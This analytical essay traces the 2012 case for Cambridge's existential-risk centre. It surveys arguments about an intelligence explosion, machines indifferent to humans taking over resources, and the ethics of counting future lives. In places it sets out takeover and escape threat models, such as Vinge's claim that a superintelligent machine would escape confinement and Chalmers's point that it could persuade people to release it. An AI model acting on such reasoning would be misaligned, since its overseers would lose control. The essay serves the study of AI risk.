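# The 2012 case for scientific research into extinction risks from advanced AI

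## The 2012 Cambridge proposal and the argument it made

Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) investigate disasters that could wipe out humanity, especially those that human technology might cause. Three men proposed the centre in 2012: Huw Price, a philosopher who had recently become Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor; Martin Rees, a cosmologist, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, the internet telephone service. Artificial intelligence (AI) was first on their list of dangers, at a time when most people knew the idea of dangerous AI from films.

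In proposing the centre, the founders argued that nobody could say how serious the danger from AI was, that this ignorance was itself worrying because so much was at stake, and that scientists should therefore study the question far more than they did. They did not claim to know that AI would destroy humanity, or even that it probably would.

### How the proposal came about

In the summer of 2011, Price and Tallinn shared a taxi while attending a conference in Copenhagen. Price asked what a founder of Skype did these days. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time persuading people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), a New York Times essay, that Tallinn also thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Taken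 literally, this implies a very high probability, since heart disease and cancer each cause about a quarter of deaths in rich countries. Price wrote that he had yet to see a strong case for quite so much pessimism, and that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic either. But he had never met anyone from the software business who took the matter so seriously.

Price already knew Rees, who had been warning for years about the misuse of biotechnology, and thought he could act as a go-between. He and Rees invited Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and during that visit the three agreed to set up a centre. The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), a Cambridge body that connects researchers with government, hosted Tallinn's lecture, which he called "The Intelligence Stairway", at Corpus Christi College on 1 February 2012. According to the abstract that CSaP (2012) published, each stair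 is a process that produces something better than itself at shaping the future: evolution produced humans, human technology then overtook evolution, and technology might in turn produce machines that overtake humans.

According to *The Intelligence Stairway*, Loveless's (2012) report on the evening for CSaP, Tallinn's core argument was that the probability of such machines is unknown but above zero, so the matter deserves attention. He estimated that about 300 people in the world might be able to build one, and thought that it would most likely happen by accident, through a bug. The technology columnist John Naughton, who was in the audience, described it in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?* as intrigued but unconvinced. One listener thought that Tallinn made far too much of chess programs and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy objected afterwards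 that ordinary insecure computer systems were the urgent danger and that talk of superior machines distracted from them. Critics of the founders' position have kept raising that objection.

Price dates the project's public launch to June 2012, when its website went live, though a thread on the LessWrong forum, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), puts the first announcement in April. In August, Price and Tallinn set out the AI case for general readers in *Artificial intelligence*, an article in The Conversation that compares AI to a suspicious package. On 25 November, the University of Cambridge announced the proposal to the press, quoting Price on a possible "Pandora's box" moment, and newspapers covered it immediately. A LessWrong reader checked sixteen of the stories and found a picture from the Terminator films in eight. CSER had no employees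 yet and was still looking for seed money. Price's New York Times essay of 27 January 2013 remains the fullest statement of his own reasons for worrying about AI risk.

### The founding statement

The statement itself runs to three short paragraphs. In the version that the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk (2012), the venture's first name, put out in December 2012, the founders begin by reporting that many scientists fear "new, extinction-level risks to our species as a whole". They name four sources of danger:

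- progress in AI;
- biotechnology and artificial life;
- nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules;
- possible extreme effects of human-caused climate change.

The founders then admitted that it was hard to tell how serious these dangers were, but wrote that this "in itself seems a cause for concern", because of "how much is at stake". Their whole case depends on this argument. Mensing (2012) quotes the same passage in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, a blog post of 5 December.

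The second paragraph proposes a response to these worries, and the third asks for money. In the second, the founders say they believe the issues "require a great deal more scientific investigation than they presently receive", a phrase the university still uses on its fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. They wanted a multidisciplinary centre to study and mitigate such risks, based in Cambridge so that it could draw on the university's reputation and expertise.

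The text omits nuclear war, presumably because the founders were writing about new risks, and it doesn't call any of the four dangers likely. It refers to "many scientists" without naming or counting them, although a list of 23 advisers appears below the founders' signatures. The list includes the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, but only four of the 23 are listed with posts in computing, robotics or cognitive science. Price later told Hebden that the founders had deliberately picked highly respected people to counter any impression of "flakiness". The list is therefore good evidence that serious people thought the subject worth studying, but much weaker evidence of what AI specialists believed.

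### Earlier work

Few of the proposal's ideas were new. The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine, whereas Price and Tallinn used the same mechanism to argue that it could threaten human survival. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay that defined and classified existential risks, and from 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which made them a subject of academic research. Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003. In California a small non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worked on how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. Tallinn had been among its ten largest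 donors since 2010, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2012), another group concerned with such dangers. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres describe its first wave as openly transhumanist, meaning committed to the hope that technology will let humans outgrow their biology. The Cambridge statement does not express that hope or depend on it.

### AI in 2012, and some terms

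AI programs in 2012 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task. In The Conversation, Price and Tallinn listed chess, trivia games, flying, driving, financial trading and the recognition of faces, speech and handwriting as fields in which machines had beaten human performance. Including driving was generous, since self-driving cars were still experimental. No program could apply its skill in one of these fields to another, and none could write software as well as a competent human programmer. That last ability worried Price and Tallinn most, because machines that had it could take over the work of improving machines. They admitted that they did not know how far machines were from matching human programmers.

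Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. The argument does not require such a machine to be self-aware, although Loveless's report of the lecture describes AGI that way. Price advised readers to ask what intelligence does and leave aside what it is. Intelligence lets humans control their environment better than any other species can, and a machine that controlled it better still would raise the same worries whether or not it was conscious.

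"Existential risk" is harder to interpret, because the founders did not use it as Bostrom did. Bostrom's definition covers any event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or would permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. It applies whatever the cause, so it includes asteroids, and it also includes a tyranny that never ends, even if everyone survives under it. Price wrote that he and his colleagues meant, "roughly", catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", in the sense that they arise from human technologies. That excludes asteroids and volcanoes, which Price considered comparatively well studied and arguably comparatively minor. It also leaves the outcome vague. If an engineered plague killed most of humanity and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, Bostrom's definition would exclude it because the damage would not be permanent,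 but Price's wording might well include it. The two definitions can also differ on how much is at stake, because Bostrom counts the loss of the future as part of the harm and Price leaves that open. The statement's own phrase, "extinction-level" risk, is the plainest of the three and means a danger that could end the species.

### The argument in six steps

Nobody set the argument out formally in 2012. The version below is put together from the statement, the two articles and the university's announcement, and applied to AI.

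1. **Advanced AI could threaten human survival.** The founders say "could" throughout. The thought, in brief, is that machines more capable than humans might rearrange the world to suit goals in which humans have no place, without any hostility. Price's comparison is with gorillas, whose habitat humans control for purposes of their own.

2. **The loss would be immense.** The statement mentions "how much is at stake" and does not try to measure it. At the least it means everyone alive, about seven billion people in 2012; many would add all the people who would otherwise have lived later. The usual way to bring in probability is to work out the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing seven billion people has an expected loss of seven million deaths, before anyone counts the unborn.

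3. **Nobody can estimate the probability well.** No machine has ever driven humanity extinct, so there are no past cases to count. Any figure is a credence, a degree of belief written as a probability, and the analysis behind the figure may itself be mistaken, a problem known as model uncertainty. Price and Tallinn wrote in The Conversation that too little was known "to estimate the risks with any high degree of confidence".

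4. **That is a reason for concern and not for comfort.** The founders defended this in at least three ways, which are not equivalent. In his lecture Tallinn held that a probability above zero was enough, which would seem to cover any danger that anyone can imagine. The suspicious package is a better argument: people send in a robot although they know that very few packages contain bombs. But there they do know the proportion, and with AI, as Price and Tallinn themselves point out, even that much reassurance is lacking. In his essay Price moves the burden of proof. He sees no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would come through the arrival of superior machines in reasonable shape, and without such grounds, he concludes, there is cause for concern.

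5. **Little research is under way.** This is a claim of neglect: the problem receives much less research than its importance warrants. A count of papers or researchers cannot establish it alone, because the claim also depends on how important the problem is, and so on the steps before it. Price suspected that part of the explanation was sociological. The subject sounded like science fiction, and he told the university's press office that it would be "an additional danger" if real risks escaped serious study for that reason.

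6. **Research could improve the odds.** Price hoped to "shift some probability from the bad side to the good", and he borrowed from Tallinn the comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing although accidents are rare and the belt occasionally makes things worse. Research might help by finding ways to make the machines safe. It might also help just by showing how large the danger is, so that people could decide better what to do about it. Decision theorists call this second benefit the value of information: how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if one learns something before making it.

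Only the first step is about AI in particular. The other five would read much the same if the first were about designer bacteria, which is how three founders with different fears could sign one statement. Rees worried most about biology, while Price and Tallinn made most of the case about AI. Someone could accept the first four steps and still doubt that research done in 2012 would be useful for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The fifth step is a claim about a particular moment, and it could stop being true, partly through the founders' own efforts, even if the danger did not change.

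## Why advanced AI was thought able to end human control

Price and Tallinn thought that AI could threaten human survival because they accepted three further claims. The first was that machines could eventually match human intelligence. The second was that once machines wrote better software than people did, they could improve themselves and far surpass humans. The third was that, unless somebody arranged otherwise, those machines would pursue goals that took no account of human beings. They argued for these claims briefly in articles for general readers, and recommended a paper by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers for a thorough treatment. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the reasoning in numbered premises so that opponents could see exactly which claims they had to reject.

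### Could a machine match the human brain?

In The Conversation, Price and Tallinn compared people who say that machines will never think to those who refused to believe in heavier-than-air flight although birds plainly flew. Brains already show that human-level intelligence can fit in something the size of a skull. Human intelligence stays fixed while computers keep improving, so the rising curve for computers and the horizontal line for humans "seem destined to intersect". This conclusion is not certain, because computers' progress could level off before they reach human-level intelligence.

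Price also gave a reason to think that engineers could build something better than the human brain. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy, and evolve by mutation and selection from the animals that already existed. Engineers work under different limits. He then challenged anyone who thought that machines would stop short of human intelligence to say where they would stop, such as at the abilities of fish or of early mammals. Doubters would also have to say what biology did next that no machine could possibly do, and Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

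The challenge works well against someone who thinks machines can never reach human-level intelligence. It is much weaker against someone who thinks they can but will take a thousand years, since that person doesn't claim there is a limit. Price conceded part of this. He wrote that biology might have hit some fundamental maximum, or that working out how the brain produces intelligence might be beyond people for the foreseeable future. He replied by asking whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it, which addresses the stakes but gives no evidence about machines.

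Chalmers reached the same conclusion by considering brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave roughly as a brain does. Every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate such a system, and a simulation that behaved like a human brain would count as human-level AI. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

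Several well-known thinkers had denied that computers could do this. J. R. Lucas argued that human minds outdo any machine, citing Gödel's theorem about what formal systems of mathematics cannot prove. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that the argument does not require an ordinary computer. Penrose himself takes the brain to be a physical mechanism that relies on unusual quantum processes, and engineers might build a device that relies on them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that even a perfect simulation might have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Price similarly asked what would stop computers from controlling the environment better than people do,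 even if they never wrote philosophy or appreciated the sublime. These replies do not answer the objection that something non-physical in the mind drives the brain and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, saw little evidence for this but did not think the matter entirely settled.

AI's record was a more ordinary reason for doubt. Researchers had promised much since the 1950s, and periods of excitement had alternated with "AI winters", when funding and interest fell. Price and Tallinn pointed out that early aviation had a poor record too. Failure does not prove that something is impossible, but a long run of failures is still evidence of how hard a problem is. Chalmers gave the record more weight, arguing that many of the optimistic predictions had not been obviously unreasonable when people made them, so their failure should change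 people's minds significantly. He did not expect human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard Tallinn speak at a Copenhagen conference in August 2011 and responded the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought AI was much further off than Tallinn believed. She saw the hard part as making something that would run as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works, rather than copying the brain's neurons and synapses. A reader commented that learning need not take long for a machine that can read Wikipedia in a few seconds. The reader was closer to being right, since developers now train AI systems on enormous quantities of text without giving them bodies. Hossenfelder also expected people to enhance human intelligence before they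 built a new kind. Chalmers had considered that route, and thought that enhanced brains might begin an intelligence explosion but that their biological core would eventually limit them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

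Good attached a condition, quoted in full in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993): the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation stops just before those words, and Price and Tallinn also leave them out, although they would have supported the founders' case. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The worry was older than his paper. According to Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good had already described the intelligence explosion in 1959.

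Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name, the "singularity". Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, he replied, "Yes, but only briefly." He complained that Good had recognized the runaway process but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

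Price and Tallinn applied the idea to programming. They wrote in The Conversation that computers had already taken over chess and several other narrow fields without harm, but that some fields matter more than others. They argued that when computers become better programmers than people, the speed of technological progress will depend on silicon rather than on human thought and conversation. This claim about speed is plausible, but it leaves open how far the process would go, and Chalmers is far more useful on that question.

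Chalmers distinguished AI, at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, by which he meant within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

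He added "absent defeaters" to each. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision to stop.

Chalmers's case for the second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine, because only some methods can be improved to produce more intelligent machines. Improving a brain emulation makes it a more faithful copy of the brain without making it more intelligent. But almost all computer programs have proved improvable, as have almost all machine learning methods. He therefore expected that a machine people had programmed or trained would soon have a superior successor.

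The third premise is Good's. Chalmers restated it without the word "intelligence", which answers the objection that nobody can define or measure intelligence. His version applies to any ability that comes in degrees, such as skill at programming. G is the level of that ability, and G′ is the highest level of G in any system that a given designer could create. An explosion requires that humans can create a system with more G than they have, and that from then on, whenever one system exceeds another in G, it also exceeds it in G′ by at least the same factor. If the first machine surpasses its makers by a factor δ, the next can surpass the first by δ, and after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human one. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

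The argument depends on the second condition, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence instead made possible a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never exceed their starting point by more than about 21 per cent. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He doubted that returns would diminish so early, because small differences in ability among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example was that Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person in his place would have invented nothing important. This example of one exceptional man does not settle how returns behave among machines. Chalmers also admitted that a sequence of machines might count as an explosion on one scale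 of intelligence but not on another, such as a logarithmic one.

Speed might make up for some of the shortfall. Suppose the designers of computers are themselves programs running on those computers, and they need two years to double the computers' speed. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the total would never exceed four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling, but possibly not before the machines were working far faster than people.

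Another gap in the founders' argument is the step from machines that program better than people to machines that control the planet. A superb programmer is not necessarily good at politics or war. Chalmers treated the connection between programming and other abilities as an open question. His best suggestion was that a machine without some ability might still be able to build another machine that had it.

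AI specialists had already considered Good's idea and mostly doubted it. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The co-chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel members working on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

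The panel's view deserves real weight, since its members were leading researchers and far closer to the subject than most of CSER's advisers. But Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for the scientists' comfort without explaining it, so readers cannot tell which of Chalmers's premises the panel rejected. The panel also met at a time when researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had at last begun to work.

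Though sceptical, the panel's members shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work to show how likely its various versions were. They disagreed with the founders about the danger, but much less about whether to study it. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the standing study of that name, which examines AI's effects, to the panel.

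### Why superior machines might leave no room for people

Tallinn's "intelligence stairway" put machines on the next step after humans. According to Loveless's summary of the lecture, Tallinn thought ecological catastrophe was almost inevitable once a machine could take control of its own destiny. The stairway has very few steps from which to generalise, though, and the next step differs importantly from the earlier ones because humans, unlike evolution, can foresee AGI. Tallinn thought that humans might avoid the last step if they were smart.

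Price argued that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, which has hardly changed for many thousands of years. Humans have only ever run the world while nothing on Earth was more intelligent than they were. If technology changes that, he concluded, nobody can assume that things will continue as before.

Price and Tallinn thought that machines in control would probably be indifferent to people, and might care about them only as much as drivers care about insects on a windscreen. They reasoned that love, happiness and even survival matter to humans because of a particular evolutionary history, which computer programs do not share. Nor did they expect machines to be hostile like film villains, since hostility is also an animal emotion.

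The gorilla comparison shows how indifference could be enough to end human control. Farmers who clear a forest may have nothing against the gorillas in it. They want the land, and the gorillas cannot stop them. The comparison is a strong argument for loss of control, because the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. It is a weaker argument for extinction, because some humans care about gorillas and spend money on protecting them. People will also have a great deal of say in how they design machines, whereas gorillas did not design humans.

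Price's "dumb optimizer" example answers part of that objection. He imagined an automated furniture factory whose only goal, not a harmful one in itself, is to produce more furniture. But almost any physical product takes materials, energy and space, and more of these allow more output. A system capable enough to work this out and act on it could raise its production enormously by taking over resources that people need to stay alive. The machine is "dumb" only in that its goal is simple. It would have to be extremely clever to find ways of achieving that goal and to overcome the people who tried to stop it, so the example depends heavily on the claim that machines will far surpass humans.

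Hossenfelder did not believe in such a machine. She wrote that an intelligent species would see that life is precious because it takes time and resources to create, and that destroying it without reason is negligence or stupidity. She advised making the machines really intelligent. Readers of *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* answered with the paperclip maximizer, a factory control program that acquires superhuman abilities but keeps its old aim of making as many paperclips as possible. Hossenfelder replied that any such system, if intelligent, would discover the benefits of diversity, which makes living things more resilient and drives adaptation. One reader objected that humans need diversity in science because each of them is biased, and that a perfectly rational agent might not. Even if she was right about diversity, many kinds of paperclip factory would satisfy the need for it,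 and her argument gives the machine no reason to keep humans as well. She did not claim to know the subject well and said she was not taking it very seriously.

Chalmers connected the question of whether a more intelligent machine would be more moral with an old disagreement in philosophy. David Hume thought a being could have any values, however rational it was, while Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself supports some values and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. On Hume's view, a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Chalmers wrote that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

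Hume's view implies that intelligence will not supply good values, so somebody would have to put them in, but it does not imply that machines will have bad ones. Price and Tallinn wrote that "by default" there was no reason to think machines would share human values, which allows that designers, who are presumably trying to make something useful, could instil them. Chalmers considered how well designers might succeed. Emulated brains would start with roughly human values, for better or worse. A programmer could write goals directly into a program. If the machine learns or evolves, its makers can only reward some kinds of behaviour and hope that the right values result. Even good values might not survive, since each machine would have to pass them on to a more capable successor.

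Vinge argued that people could not keep a superintelligent machine confined. He compared it to a person imprisoned by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would find a way out. Chalmers judged perfect confinement either impossible, because a superintelligent machine could persuade people to release it, or pointless, because a machine that has no effect on people is of no use to them. He still recommended testing early, weaker systems in simulated worlds and giving them as little information about humans as possible.

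### How the argument looks in 2026

Price and Tallinn offered two reasons in 2012 for thinking that machines would catch up. One was Moore's law, by which the computing power that fits on a chip doubles every two years. The other was a study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggesting that scientists might be able to scan and copy human brains by about the middle of the century. AI went on to advance through faster chips and artificial neural networks, without anyone copying a brain. These networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and they learn by adjusting the strength of the connections over huge numbers of examples. Good had come closer to predicting this in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes and doubted that anyone would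 succeed by writing an intelligent program line by line.

The change of route partly supports and partly weakens the claim about indifference. As Chalmers said, makers who train a machine influence its values without setting them directly. But developers train today's systems on vast amounts of human writing, so these systems are not the products of an alien history that Price and Tallinn had in mind. They learn a great deal about what people value, although this does not mean they care about it. Chalmers also advised keeping machines ignorant of humans, and developers have done the opposite.

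The best evidence on "software writing software" comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its own software in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) puts the share in the low single digits in February 2025 and mentions an Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company said that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

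These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in looking advanced. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company, valued at almost a trillion dollars, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Even at face value, the figures don't measure an intelligence explosion. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as much progress, since code can be long-winded or unimportant, and programming is only part of the work. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which is an example of Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If programming took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster. The share of code that machines write also cannot exceed 100 per cent, and Good's argument is about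 what happens after that point, when each generation of machines designs the next.

The part of the founders' forecast that sounded most fanciful in 2012 was that machines would do much of the programming that goes into better machines. This has largely come true at one leading company. But an intelligence explosion should produce a lasting acceleration in progress, and counting the code machines write cannot show whether that has begun. The proportionality thesis, on which the explosion depends, remains untested because people still direct the research and no machine has yet designed its successor alone.

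Anthropic describes three possible outcomes, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall because gains level off or because energy and chips run short. AI might keep multiplying what people can do while people control the direction. Or AI systems might build their successors entirely by themselves. The company considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is on the second path. It also says the third outcome might increase the risk of humans losing control. This warning from an AI developer is much closer to Price and Tallinn's position than to the AAAI panel's.

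Chalmers guessed that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be motivation, because people or the machines themselves might choose not to take the next step. Anthropic has now argued, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing. Fortune described the company's position more strongly, as urging a pause across the industry. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of such machines. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

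## What would be lost in an extinction

The founders' appeal to "how much is at stake" matters because the greater the harm, the smaller the probability needed to justify research. They did not estimate the harm. Other people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mostly because some count only people who are already alive and others also count everyone who might live later.

### Parfit's comparison

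The best-known argument for counting the whole future is a comparison by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace with two imaginary nuclear wars, one that leaves only one person in a hundred alive and another that leaves no survivors.

Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to think the opposite, since the first war accounts for nearly all the deaths. But extinction would end the history of civilization, which survivors could resume. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

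Parfit thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would mourn the loss of all the happiness future people would have had. Others see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would mourn the loss of future achievements in these areas. The argument therefore does not depend on adding up the happiness in people's lives. This matters because Parfit had argued earlier in the book that simple adding leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He admitted that he had found no satisfactory theory to replace simple adding.

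His ranking depends on the survivors being able to rebuild. One per cent of the world's population in 1984 was nearly 50 million people, and he assumed they could carry on human history. If they could never rebuild, the two wars would be much closer in badness.

An extinction caused by AI would also differ from Parfit's war because it would leave intelligent machines behind. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include them. If the machines had rich conscious lives and continued human science and art, someone who cares about those achievements might think that much of what matters had survived. If all that remained was an automated furniture factory, none of it would have. Price wrote that it was not clear who "we" would be after such a transition, since people might live under superior machines, merge with them or turn into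 something no longer human. The founders' statement refers more simply to risks to "our species", so under it the end of humanity is a loss whatever comes afterwards.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many future lives would be lost in an extinction. He supposed that at least a billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100, or 10¹⁶ lives. This cautious figure leaves out people who might settle other planets and minds that might run on computers. His estimates that included them were vastly higher.

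He then considered a reduction in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point", in a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes in order to criticize it. One percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, it comes to 10⁸, or 100 million lives in expectation. The same sum for the people alive in 2012 gives a very different result:

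| Cut in the risk of extinction | Counting 7 billion people alive in 2012 | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) | 70 lives | 100 million lives |
| One percentage point (10⁻²) | 70 million lives | 100 trillion lives |

Suppose a research programme costs a billion dollars. If it cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, it costs about $14 million for each expected life saved among people alive today. Even rich countries usually pay less than that to save a life, so the programme could be good value only if future generations are counted too. If it cuts the risk by a whole percentage point, it costs about $14 per life, which is good value even if only people alive today are counted. These figures don't show whether a billion dollars could achieve either reduction.

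Bostrom drew a practical rule from his estimates, which he called maxipok. It says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He went further in an earlier essay, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, writing that for risk-neutral utilitarians who add up everyone's happiness, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

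Bostrom limited maxipok in two ways. It applies when someone acts out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so it does not require parents to neglect their children. It is also only a rule of thumb, since preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. No action can rule out extinction, so every option has the same worst case, and people following maximin might as well live as if there were no tomorrow. A weakness of maxipok is that it treats all OK outcomes alike, though one future without catastrophe could be much better than another.

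### Do people who may never exist count?

Beckstead, Singer and Wage describe a view on which bringing someone into existence cannot be a benefit, however good the person's life. Philosophers call such views person-affecting, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such a view, extinction harms only people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* that counting only the present generation reverses Parfit's ranking, because the war that kills 99 per cent then does nearly as much damage as extinction.

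The physicist Adrian Kent took the opposite side in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an essay about whether particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. He saw no good reason to value a stranger alive today over a stranger in the future. He also cited British radiation guidelines that protect future people at least as much as people alive today. But those guidelines protect whoever will exist, and someone can accept that duty without thinking it good to create more people. Kent's other reason is more persuasive. He thought lives have value largely because they form part of a continuing human history. If so, extinction would kill the people now alive and also take away some of the value of their lives.

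Strict person-affecting views also have trouble with ordinary policies. Parfit observed that a choice about energy or resources changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so, after a few generations, which people exist. If the policy causes a disaster centuries later, its victims would never have existed without it, so it was not worse for them. Hardly anyone concludes that the policy was harmless. This suggests that future people matter in a way that strict person-affecting views miss, although it does not show that a missing billion years is as bad as 10¹⁶ deaths.

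Someone who counts possible people must count them consistently. Alexandrie and Eden note that ordinary lifesaving, such as giving out mosquito nets, also affects how many people exist later. Suppose the population always grows by the same percentage, so adding a given fraction to it today adds the same fraction to every later generation. Saving 70 people out of seven billion then adds one part in 100 million to the whole future, the same expected gain as from Bostrom's tiny cut in extinction risk. Preventing extinction has the advantage over ordinary lifesaving only if populations tend to return to some natural size after a loss, as Parfit assumed they would after the war.

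Economists also give the future less weight, usually by discounting later benefits at 3 to 5 per cent a year, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh. At 5 per cent, a benefit that recurs every year forever is worth only about 20 times one year's benefit, so the billion years would count for roughly 20. Leigh objected that if the rate applied to lives, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. Discounting money makes sense because money earns interest and later generations will probably be richer, but neither fact makes a later death less bad. Even at 5 per cent, extinction would amount to a loss of about 20 years of life for everyone on Earth.

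### Would the future be long, and can anyone influence it?

One good reason to discount future lives is that another disaster may come first and prevent those people from ever existing. Thorstad argues that Bostrom's calculation neglects this. The 10¹⁶ lives are at stake this century only if humanity would otherwise survive for ten million centuries, and many people who worry about existential risk think the risk is far too high for that. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk is one in six for the coming century.

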